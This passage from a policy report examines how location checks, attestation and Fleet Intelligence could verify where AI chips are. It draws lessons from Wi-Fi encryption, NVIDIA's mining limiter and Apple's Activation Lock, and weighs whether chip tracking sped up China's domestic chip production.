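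Physical inspections, which both groups rate highly, can also fail. A 2026 indictment accuses three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and of showing inspectors non-working replicas of the missing servers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should confirm that the equipment runs. They add that a signed reply from a powered-on chip would be stronger evidence than a serial number on a label. CSET's plan, by contrast, uses inspections to confirm the electronic check.

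The location check also can't track chips during shipping and storage, because a chip can't respond until it is installed and connected to a network. If a chip goes missing on the way, the only clue is that it never starts responding, which someone will notice only if they are expecting a response. CSET's central record of intended locations would show which chips should be responding. Even then, a lack of response wouldn't prove that a chip is missing, because some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the internet. Those sites would need an inspection or some other method.

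### Measurements on real chips

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the ping check has already worked on H100s. Longview Philanthropy describes an initial prototype that trusts the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, whereas a stronger version would have the NVIDIA chip sign the reply itself. Longview also lists as open questions how accurate the estimates would be if someone interfered with the timing, and how well the keys would resist extraction. A regulator would be relying on these parts of the system, which were still untested.

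*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports measured error figures from a small experiment. The researchers rented five GPUs from cloud companies and tried to work out where some of them were, with only an ordinary customer's access and no help from NVIDIA.

In a crude first attempt, they timed replies from 30 landmarks with published coordinates, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine wrong cities, including New York, Tokyo and Johannesburg, but could not distinguish the declared site, Sofia, from Reykjavik.

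Measuring in the other direction, towards the GPU and from many more places, worked much better. The test of a B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, used 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a public network that volunteers and companies host for testing internet connections. The results placed the chip within 44 km of its declared data centre and excluded all 11 decoy locations. The nearest device got its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was within 79 km of it. For an older V100, the same method with 167 devices placed the chip within 270 km of its declared site and again excluded all 11 decoys. The V100 result was less precise mostly because the nearest device was farther away, and its response time could only place the chip within 298 km of it.

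Two chips are too few to estimate how often the method would fail in practice. The providers declared the sites themselves, so the figures measure how closely the timing agreed with their statements. The providers also had no particular reason to interfere. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that an owner with physical control can refuse to run the test, and they claim results only for hosts that cooperate.

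Of the 169 devices in the B200 test, one reported a reply that was physically impossible for its registered position, probably because the register was wrong. The experimenters found the error by comparing that device with the other 168. A network with only a few landmarks in each region would have fewer to compare, which is another reason to want a careful operator.

The experiment also tested whether a GPU can be recognised by its fingerprint, the pattern of small variations in how long each part of the chip takes to reach memory. On one GPU this pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and a simple classifier matched measurements from two GPUs to the right one every time. But the two GPUs were different products, and a regulator would need to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model. For that, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting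 for Location Verification*, report re-identification rates of up to 100 per cent, also in small tests.

There is less evidence on the other first-stage checks. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype that measures power as an example of a guarantee processor that engineers could add to existing hardware. The prototype suggests that outside measurement is practical, but the treaty plans would also require knowing how accurate estimates based on power use are across many kinds of job. Petrie and Aarne also mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that in 2025 were building signed records of how a developer had trained a model.

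### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA runs the largest deployed location check. It announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The software let customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

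The software combines telemetry, the operating data that servers report about themselves, with the delay in communicating with those servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to prove the identity and location of their chips, and BIS uses the records in its audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026).

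Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool, but NVIDIA has steadily moved towards requiring it. In November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, eight months after the industry's trade association had called tracking mandates potentially infeasible, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool from all neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. The software is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and NVIDIA gave no date for the requirement to begin.

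This sequence gives some support to the stepping-stone hypothesis. Within a year, a voluntary product that runs on existing chips had become a condition of doing business, and a regulator had begun to use its records. The sequence also gives some support to the lock-in hypothesis, because a system run by NVIDIA could become the standard simply by being first, before BIS has compared it with the independently operated system that CSET recommends.

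NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This figure shows how widely customers have installed the tool but is little evidence of how well it works. Customers who volunteered for monitoring were probably the least likely to be smuggling, and the total is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that may have reached China in two years. Making the tool compulsory for neoclouds will bring in some riskier customers, so results after the requirement begins should be more informative than those so far.

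False alarms will matter as much as coverage. If a monthly check wrongly flagged one GPU in 1,000, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 false leads a month, and someone would have to investigate each one. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS's main difficulty is its small budget and outdated technology, and the administration's request of $450 million for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall.

### The security record of attestation

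Most of these checks depend on attestation, since a landmark server uses the signature to identify which chip has answered. Academic teams with physical access to current server hardware have undermined its attestation. The consequences differ between the three settings that CNAS distinguishes.

The checks have little benefit for an ordinary company. Longview Philanthropy thinks regulators could verify such a company's behaviour without any special hardware mechanism. A signed reply from a chip would still be cheaper than sending an inspector.

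The record matters most for a covert adversary, such as a distributor that diverts chips. A valid signature from a chip it holds is now weaker evidence than it seemed when NVIDIA released the H100. Longview still considers this setting the most promising for technical work, because such an adversary fears detection. Seals, surprise inspections and central records would have to provide more of the deterrence. Fingerprints might also help. Tee and Happel propose them as a replacement for stored keys, which an attacker with physical access might extract.

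Attestation on today's servers gives very little assurance against a government that holds the chips openly. Longview thinks hardware mechanisms probably cannot stop such an adversary from tampering.

### Which trials could build trust

The H100 prototype, the power-measurement device and the fingerprint tests showed that checks are feasible when everyone involved cooperates, and CSET's simulations add an estimate of relative cost. These results help a government decide whether to try a check, but not whether to rely on one, because nobody in these trials stood to gain from a wrong result.

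The cloud experiment is also mainly a feasibility test, but outsiders can check its result. Alpay and Alpay took their best measurements over a public network and recorded the identification number of each, so anyone can retrieve the data and repeat the calculation. A government that distrusted American landmark servers might accept a system built this way more readily, particularly if it could choose some of the landmarks itself.

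Fleet Intelligence is the first of these checks to apply at scale to companies that might want to evade it, so its record could directly affect how much people trust the system. That would require NVIDIA or BIS to publish how many alarms it raised, how many had innocent explanations, how long each took to settle and whether any led to diverted chips. Customers would also learn how NVIDIA uses the information. If the records stay private, only BIS and NVIDIA could have grounds to trust the system.

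Deliberate attempts to break a check are the other source of evidence. Longview offered to fund them, either by experienced security teams or in competitions where one side builds a mechanism and the other attacks it. It wanted results that would convince observers without technical training. A failed attack by a well-funded team is better evidence of a check's strength than a year of operation without detected violations, because successful evasion and honest compliance would look the same in the records.

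Avellar and Grunewald hope that export controls will be a testing ground for methods that later international agreements could use. Experience with servers, registers and follow-up inspections would probably transfer. Trust between rivals is harder to practise under export controls, because an American company is checking its customers on behalf of the American government. Two governments could rehearse a treaty more closely by running the landmarks together and checking chips in each other's data centres, and they could start with a few hundred chips on each side.

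## Earlier technologies that were secured in two steps

No AI chip has yet completed a staged roadmap, and NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the largest first-stage check in use, is only about a year old. Wi-Fi encryption, NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining and Apple's Activation Lock have longer track records. Each began with a quick measure that relied heavily on software and later received a stronger version.

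These analogies differ from AI chips mainly in who wants the protection to work. Wi-Fi encryption and Activation Lock protect the device's owner, whereas a governance check restricts the owner, who may want it to fail. The mining limiter also restricted owners, but it was one company's commercial policy, without a regulator's backing. The relevant questions for each case are whether the first step protected anything, whether it delayed the second, how much of it the second step reused, and who paid for the replacement.

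### Wi-Fi's interim encryption

The original Wi-Fi standard encrypted traffic with Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which proved badly flawed. According to IEEE (2004), the engineering body that writes the standard, work on a replacement officially began on 30 May 2001 and ended with approval on 24 June 2004. In October 2002, the Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade association that certifies products, announced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), a subset of the unfinished standard. "We had to do something sooner," its chairman said in Internet News' *WPA*.

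WPA used the Temporal Key Integrity Protocol (TKIP), a transitional scheme for devices that could not run the stronger Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). TKIP kept WEP's cipher, so existing equipment could run it, and the Wi-Fi Alliance expected most vendors to supply it through firmware and software updates. AES needs more computing power. In its *Q&A WPA2*, the Wi-Fi Alliance told customers that some WPA products might be upgradable through software to WPA2, the AES-based version, but others might need new hardware.

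The first certified WPA products appeared in April 2003, six months after the announcement, and certified WPA2 products followed in September 2004. New buyers therefore got better protection about 16 months sooner than if the industry had waited for WPA2. Owners of older equipment gained more because their equipment could not run AES.

It is unclear whether WPA delayed the full standard. In 2002 the chairman expected approval around September 2003, and it came nine months after that date. But IEEE had started the project well before WPA existed, and standards often run late for other reasons. The evidence that WPA delayed adoption is clearer. Before WPA2 went on sale, the Wi-Fi Alliance told customers that they "need not wait" for it. In 2005 it still described WPA as secure and said that WPA2 did not address any flaw in WPA. Researchers published practical attacks on TKIP in 2008.

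By then there was much more equipment to replace. The research firm Synergy credited WPA with a marked increase in sales of wireless equipment to companies. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *WPA2 Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Products* (2006) announced that newly certified products had to include WPA2 from March 2006. For the 18 months before that, a manufacturer could still certify a new product that had only the interim scheme.

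#### A deadline that slipped

The Wi-Fi Alliance's plan for retiring TKIP appeared about six years after TKIP's replacement. Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, described the plan's stages in its *Advisory* (2010). New access points could no longer use TKIP alone from January 2011, and the ban would extend to all new devices from January 2012. Mixed mode, in which an access point accepts both TKIP and AES, could continue until January 2014.

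That last date passed without a ban. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Removal of TKIP from Wi-Fi Devices* (March 2015) discouraged mixed mode but still allowed manufacturers to offer it in a product's main settings. It also let them keep a TKIP-only option in a secondary menu for customers with old devices.

Use of TKIP, a stopgap now more than 20 years old, fell slowly. Vanhoef and Piessens (2016), in *A Security Analysis of the WPA-TKIP and TLS Security Protocols*, found that two-thirds of encrypted networks used it around November 2012 and more than half still did in 2016, 12 years after IEEE approved the replacement. Astillo, Sengupta and Vanhoef (2026), in *Open Challenges for Secure and Scalable Wi-Fi Connectivity in Rural Areas*, recorded the networks they passed while driving through parts of the Philippines and India. TKIP was still available on 19.6 per cent of 2,620 networks in the Philippines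 and 13.2 per cent of 6,464 in India. These figures do not form a single trend, because the surveys cover different places and the 2026 one counts networks that support TKIP, whether or not they use it.

Mixed mode explains some of this persistence. Each access point has one key for traffic addressed to all its devices, and according to Jisc's *WLAN problems arising from the continued use of WPA / TKIP*, a single TKIP device causes the access point to use the weaker scheme for that traffic. Every device on the network then loses some protection so that one old device can stay connected. A data centre with two generations of AI chips could have a similar problem if its inspectors accepted the weaker kind of evidence from every chip.

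Old products also affected the standard. Members of the IEEE group considered deleting both WEP and TKIP in 2018 but could not agree, partly because products on the market still used them. Graham Smith's *Resolution for WEP/TKIP removal* (2022) lists mixed mode among the obstacles. According to Carpenter's *Watch Out! It's Now Obsolete* (2020), the 2020 edition was set to call WEP "obsolete", a label that usually comes before removal, but TKIP only "deprecated", a label that features have kept for ten years or more. A later draft moved TKIP to "obsolete" as well. But Malinen's *WEP removal* (2022) points out that the editors could not yet delete all the WEP text, because the definition of TKIP, the stopgap that reused parts of WEP, refers to it.

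#### What WPA2 reused and who paid

WPA users could keep most of what they had set up when they moved to WPA2. Both versions identified users in the same way, with a shared password at home or an authentication server in a larger organisation, and certified WPA2 products worked with WPA ones. A company that had installed a server and registered its staff for WPA could keep both. The approval process for AI chips' operating licences would probably carry over in the same way from firmware checks to purpose-built hardware.

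Suppliers paid for the first step and owners paid for the second. Microsoft (2003), for example, gave Windows XP users a free update, whereas the Wi-Fi Alliance's 2015 note advised network administrators to buy equipment that supported WPA2. Many owners had little reason to hurry, because an old access point still worked and nobody else could switch it off.

Some of the insecure equipment that remained belonged to owners who never took even the free upgrade from WEP to WPA, so WPA was not to blame for all of it. In a survey of industrial Wi-Fi networks, *In Numeris Veritas* (2025) found that 6.3 per cent still used WEP, 5.8 per cent used WPA and 73.9 per cent used WPA2. Without WPA, many of the owners who did upgrade would probably have stayed on WEP until they bought new equipment.

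### NVIDIA's mining limiter

The second case is closer to AI governance because a maker of graphics processors limited what customers could do with them. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers had trouble finding them. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that NVIDIA's new RTX 3060 would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency often mined on graphics cards at the time, and run them at about half speed. NVIDIA launched a separate line of cards for miners at the same time.

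The limiter failed on some RTX 3060s within three weeks of the card's launch on 25 February because NVIDIA released a driver containing code meant for internal development. A driver is the software through which a computer controls its graphics card. Ryan Smith explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021) that the card accepted this one because NVIDIA had signed it. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were already in circulation and had no expiry date. The damage was limited because some other restrictions still worked and the driver ran on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

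NVIDIA's next version dealt with this weakness. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) reported that the firmware on the new cards would not work with drivers older than a set version, much like rollback protection. NVIDIA put the limiter on revised RTX 3060s from mid-May and on newly made cards of three more powerful models from late May. It left out the RTX 3090, which fewer miners wanted because of its high price. NVIDIA released a third version with two models in 2022.

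| Version | Introduced | Cards | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | February 2021 | RTX 3060 | NVIDIA's own driver lifted it in some configurations in March 2021 |
| Second | May 2021 | Revised RTX 3060 and new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080; later models too | Miners reached 70% of full speed in August 2021 and 100% in May 2022 |
| Third | 2022 | RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB | Miners reached about 90% of full speed in May 2022 |

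The second version of the limiter worked fully for about three months and partly for another nine. Miners defeated it completely a little over 14 months after the first limited card was released. The dates for the miners' progress come from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

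NVIDIA's limiter on the RTX 3060 made the card less valuable to miners while it worked. Ryan Smith put the profit from an unrestricted card at around $5 a day in March 2021. If half speed meant roughly half the profit, an operation with 1,000 cards would have lost about $2,500 a day, or more than $900,000 a year. That loss explains the effort miners put into defeating the limiter, especially as they risked little by trying. It is harder to know whether the limiter helped more cards reach gamers. Cryptocurrency prices, the supply of chips and NVIDIA's special mining cards all changed over the same period, so a fall in card prices would not show how much the limiter had contributed.

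The second version arrived within three months of the first, and there is no sign that the first delayed it. Some of the approach carried over, including signature checks and the combination of firmware with drivers. But NVIDIA seems to have made each version in response to problems with the previous one, and it published too little technical detail to show how much of the protection, if any, moved into silicon.

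NVIDIA applied the limiter only to newly made cards of the three more powerful models, as Wuebbling assured existing owners in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, and had card makers label the restricted ones. Nobody had to replace a card, which avoided a conflict with customers but left every unrestricted card in use. A government that applied governance checks only to new chips would face the same tradeoff.

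TechPowerUp reported that a later NVIDIA driver removed the limiter without any mention in the release notes, apparently to help sell remaining stock. Ethereum had stopped relying on mining in September 2022, so the limiter had lost its original purpose. A company that can update its products can drop a restriction as easily as it can add one, and it may do so for reasons unrelated to whether the restriction works.

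### Apple's Activation Lock

Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone's software in 2013. The feature links a phone to its owner's Apple account, and Apple's servers will not reactivate an erased phone without the owner's credentials. This need for remote approval makes Activation Lock more like an operating licence than the other two cases are.

Police in New York, San Francisco and London recorded fewer iPhone thefts in the months after the lock's launch, and campaigners for a compulsory "kill switch" on all smartphones credited it for the drop. The lock may have reduced thefts, but other kinds of street crime were changing too, so a before-and-after count cannot isolate its effect. Thieves could still sell locked phones for parts.

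In 2024 Apple extended Activation Lock, introduced in 2013, from whole iPhones to individual components such as batteries, cameras and screens. The second step reused the accounts and servers of the first and reached ordinary owners through a software update. Repairers and refurbishers may be unable to reuse a legitimate phone or part if its previous owner forgot to release it. Second-hand AI chips would probably have the same problem. The 11-year gap suggests that Apple was under little pressure to extend the lock, but the first step does not seem to have hindered the second.

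### Conditions for a successful second step

The Wi-Fi replacement arrived partly because its designers were already working on it when the stopgap, WPA, appeared. WPA was a subset of the new standard, so much of what people built for it still worked afterwards. The mining limiter had no such planned successor. This is a reason to fund the design of governance hardware for AI chips before or alongside the firmware release.

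Designing the replacement early did not remove the stopgap. That required an end date, which the Wi-Fi Alliance published late, applied to new products and then postponed in part. The rules were much stricter for the 6 GHz band, a range of radio frequencies that Wi-Fi began using around 2020. According to Carpenter, the standard allowed neither WEP nor TKIP there. This was easy to impose because no older device used the band. Governments could similarly require governance silicon in every large cluster built after a certain date, while older clusters continued with first-stage checks.

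Retiring the older chips themselves would be harder. A regulator that issues operating licences can stop renewing them for a chip generation, a power the Wi-Fi Alliance never had. But the owner of a data centre full of expensive chips would object far more than the owner of an old access point. An end date is more believable if the buyer knows it when buying the chips and the price reflects it, or if the government has agreed to pay compensation.

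It also helps if one party can update every device. NVIDIA shipped a stronger limiter about two months after its accident, while the Wi-Fi industry, with hundreds of companies and a standards group that worked by consensus, spent more than a decade trying to retire TKIP. AI chips have few designers, so their situation is closer to NVIDIA's. However, a single mistake also reaches everyone. Petrie warned in 2024 that a flawed but properly signed firmware release could remain usable indefinitely on chips whose owners had last updated them before it came out. Requiring a second signature from an outside body might catch such a release but would also slow urgent repairs.

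The owner's interests may matter most. People who used WPA or Activation Lock generally wanted the protection, so they had a reason to install the stronger version. Miners had a reason to remove the limiter and faced no penalty for trying. In CNAS's terms, they were open adversaries, though with much less money than a state. A first-stage check might last much longer at an allied cloud company, which has more to lose. For a buyer who faces no penalty, the limiter's three months of full effect is a better planning figure than the many years that Wi-Fi's interim scheme stayed in use. It is still only a rough guide, because the limiter had to recognise one kind of calculation among many, while an operating licence can stop them all.

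The Wi-Fi record is probably too pessimistic about how long older hardware would remain a large share of what is in use. An access point can stay in service for a decade or more, whereas fast growth in AI computing power would soon reduce chips without governance silicon to a small share of the total. The rules written for those chips could last much longer, though. IEEE's editors were still working around WEP in 2022, 18 years after IEEE approved its replacement.

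## Whether early checks speed up independent chip supply in China

The lock-in hypothesis predicts that early checks will push China to make its own chips sooner. China is replacing American AI chips quickly, and its officials have publicly objected to American plans for tracking chips. But the United States had been restricting China's chip supply for years before Congress took up chip tracking, and China had been planning to replace foreign chips even before those restrictions. The tracking proposals probably affected the timing of one decision, in August 2025, to discourage purchases of a particular NVIDIA chip, but there is much less evidence that they changed how many chips China makes.

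### The dispute over the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20, a weaker relative of the H100, to stay under US performance limits. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to sell even this chip to China, which stopped sales. In May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In July NVIDIA said it would resume H20 sales.

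On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device) in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. The CAC noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown functions.

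NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that chips should not have backdoors or kill switches at all, because hackers and hostile governments would look for ways to use them. Some supporters of chip controls had compared a kill switch to the feature that lets people find or erase a lost phone. Reber replied that phone owners choose and control that feature, but would not control a hardware kill switch.

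That distinction has become harder for NVIDIA to maintain now that it plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for GPU rental companies abroad. Customers still install the software themselves, but those who refuse may lose access to new chips.

By mid-August 2025 news agencies were reporting that Chinese officials had advised companies against buying the H20, especially for government work. The sale was legal under American rules by then, since the Trump administration had offered to allow it in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Fortune, 2025). The CAC's security complaint may not have been the only reason for the advice. In July the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said on television that America was withholding its best chips from China and wanted to sell enough of the others to get Chinese developers addicted. The Financial Times reported that the remarks insulted senior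 Chinese officials and contributed to the guidance.

The H20 contained no known governance function, so Beijing was reacting to a bill and to published research. If a proposal alone can provoke a buyer, skipping the firmware stage and waiting for purpose-built governance hardware would not avoid the reaction. A government that openly planned to put an off-switch in every chip sold after 2029 would probably face a similar complaint when it announced the plan. Waiting would help only if the later hardware were easier for China to accept, for example because Chinese engineers could inspect it.

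### From the H200 approval to the end of sales

The H200 is more capable than the H20, another chip from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Washington approved the sale of the H200 to China in January 2026, but Beijing restricted Chinese companies from buying it, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). The arrangement sent the chips through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

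NVIDIA's production plans show how uncertain the policy was. On 5 March, Semafor relayed a report that the company had stopped making the chips. Twelve days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was restarting production and had purchase orders from many customers in China. Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026) noted that Beijing still had to approve any sales and was pressing companies to use Chinese chips, although the H200 was more powerful than anything Chinese makers offered.

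In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. The US allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

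NVIDIA then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. On 17 November NVIDIA's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company's forecast for the quarter that includes December assumed no further sales of this kind. China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

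The episode is the closest thing to an experiment on denied access. Washington partly lifted the restriction, and purchases stayed low for seven months. The experiment is imperfect because the chip belonged to an older generation, carried a 25 per cent charge and could have become unavailable again at any time. If the condition about keeping chips outside the mainland came from Beijing, it suggests that Beijing was more concerned with keeping the home market for Huawei than with preventing tracking, because an American agency could more easily inspect or track a chip in Malaysia than one in Shanghai.

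### Chip supply before and after July 2025

Chinese buyers received about 4 million AI accelerator cards in 2025, according to the market research firm IDC, whose figures are the most widely quoted. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* reported that NVIDIA shipped 2.2 million of them, or 55 per cent, and Chinese makers 1.65 million, or 41 per cent. Huawei accounted for 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

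In the first half of 2026 NVIDIA's share of China's AI-chip market fell to 34 per cent and Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). NVIDIA shipped 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Across the whole market, GPU shipments fell 26 per cent over the year to 991,000, while shipments of other accelerators rose nearly 80 per cent to 1.016 million, according to an IDC breakdown in 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026), an article on a Chinese investment site. In the table below, shipments for the first half of 2025 are estimated from these growth rates, and those for the second half by subtracting the first-half estimates from the 2025 totals.

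| Period | All AI chips shipped in China | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's share | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | about 1.9 million | about 1.2 million | about 64% | over 300,000 |
| July–December 2025 | about 2.1 million | about 1.0 million | about 47% | about 500,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 2.0 million | 678,000 | 34% | 572,000 |

The 2025 rows are approximate, because IDC rounded its totals and may have counted slightly different products in its two reports. Earlier figures are less reliable. Huang told the Associated Press that NVIDIA had about 95 per cent of the market before the export controls, in a story that ChinaTechNews republished as *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). He was arguing against the controls, so he had a reason to choose a high number. If he was right, NVIDIA's share fell about 31 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025, or roughly 6 points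 per half-year. It then fell 17 points in the half-year that began a month before the summons and 13 in the next one.

The decline became two to three times faster in the middle of 2025. The summons, the H20 licence requirement, Lutnick's remarks, the 15 per cent charge and a large expansion of Huawei's output all happened then. Together they caused the extra loss of perhaps 18 points over the year, so the tracking proposals cannot have caused more than that and probably caused much less.

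Huawei's output is better evidence. It grew by about 70 per cent from the first half of 2025 to the second, but by only about 12 per cent in the following half-year. Turning a silicon wafer into finished chips takes several months, so Huawei must have ordered much of what it shipped in late 2025 before the CAC summoned NVIDIA. If the dispute had persuaded Huawei to make more chips, the increase should have appeared in 2026, but growth slowed instead. The dispute could have affected who bought Huawei's chips much sooner than it affected how many were made.

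Huawei was also almost certainly working on its Ascend 950 AI chip before Cotton introduced the bill, because such chips take years to design. In September 2025 it announced the 950, 960 and 970 for release between 2026 and 2028. Computing power would roughly double with each generation, and Huawei would supply its own high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator. The announcement may have been timed to reassure Chinese buyers who were losing access to NVIDIA chips.

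#### How independent the supply really is

中金在线 puts the domestic share at about 64 per cent in the first half of 2026, which is only just possible. The five largest Chinese makers had 47 per cent between them, and the smallest of the five, Hygon, had 3 per cent. The remaining 17 points would have to come from about six firms that each presumably sold less than Hygon, plus any that IDC does not track. The same article expects Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips to be only a little over 40 per cent for 2026, perhaps because that forecast measures value instead of units. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) makes the safer claim that the share is above 50 per cent.

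NVIDIA's share is uncertain too. Huang said in October 2025 that it had fallen to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*), yet IDC counted about a million NVIDIA chips in the second half of that year. Huang may have meant licensed sales of current data-centre products. IDC did not say which chips make up its 34 per cent for 2026, or whether they include the banned B200 and B300 (凤凰网, 2026, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*). Smuggled chips could be part of the total, but the estimated 450,000 smuggled over 2024 and 2025 are far too few to explain all of it.

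Counting chips also hides differences in quality. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, said some of this training may have taken place in data centres abroad. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek delayed a model after persistent technical problems in training it on Chinese chips. Those chips were less stable, exchanged data more slowly and had worse software.

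Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Chinese chips have caught up faster at it. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, most Chinese chip makers needed more than ten days to adapt their software to it. In October 2026, several of them supported a new model, Step 5 Preview, the day it was released, according to 中金在线.

Manufacturing is still the main limit on China's independent chip supply. China has nearly 30 per cent of the world's capacity for chips at 28 nanometres and above, but leading accelerators need newer, much finer processes. American and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so its factories make fine features with older machines, which costs more and produces more defective chips. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. Several Chinese companies in AI chips and advanced packaging have orders into 2027. DIGITIMES's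 *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* nevertheless forecasts that Chinese firms will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 per cent, with Huawei supplying more than half of the domestic market.

While Chinese factories are full, a new reason to avoid American chips cannot quickly increase Chinese chip production. It leaves Chinese AI companies with less computing power, at least for a year or two. In the longer term, it affects supply through investment, because a chip maker that knows its government will keep foreign products out can borrow and build with more confidence.

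### Policy, denial or distrust

China's effort to replace foreign chips is older than any of the American measures discussed here. Its national chip investment fund dates from 2014, the Made in China 2025 plan from 2015 and its national AI strategy from 2017. CNAS (2025) argued in an August commentary that Xi Jinping had backed efforts to replace NVIDIA long before Washington restricted its exports. It also described a habit of taking foreign suppliers' trade secrets, building up domestic competitors and then pushing the suppliers out. 中金在线 lists four Chinese policy documents from 2023 and 2024 that promoted domestic AI chips or standards for them, all issued before the tracking bill but after the October 2022 controls.

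Supporters of chip sales to China say that developers who learn NVIDIA's software will stay dependent on it. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) concludes that sales are unlikely to create a lasting dependence. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) also disputes the idea, calling it a reassuring story. Beijing's refusal of most H200s supports these doubts. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better NVIDIA hardware.

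Policy plans alone do not explain the timing well. China had these plans for seven years before the 2022 controls, and by Huang's account NVIDIA still had 95 per cent of the market. Chinese companies preferred its chips and could buy them. The controls created a large group of customers with no alternative to domestic chips, which the plans had not done. Castro (2026) argues against the controls in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) likewise links years of American restrictions to the loss of the Chinese market. The game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation, would predict something similar.

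People who defend the controls answer that they hold back Chinese AI. The analyst Sanders told The Cipher Brief that they remain effective even with present levels of smuggling. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for his company and that money never was. Both sides could be right, because the same restriction can slow down a company that trains models and enrich a Chinese company that sells chips. Critics sometimes stretch the argument of Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which is that Chinese laboratories work around hardware limits with more efficient algorithms. It does not argue that the controls cause China to build its own chips.

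Distrust of American functions inside the chip is the explanation that matters most for a staged roadmap. The CAC's statement supports it by naming the tracking proposals as a reason for the summons. However, governments choose which reasons they publish, and Beijing had already made a security argument against an American chipmaker when nobody had proposed tracking its chips. In May 2023 the CAC announced that the memory maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. A security complaint is also the kind that an internet regulator has the power to act on.

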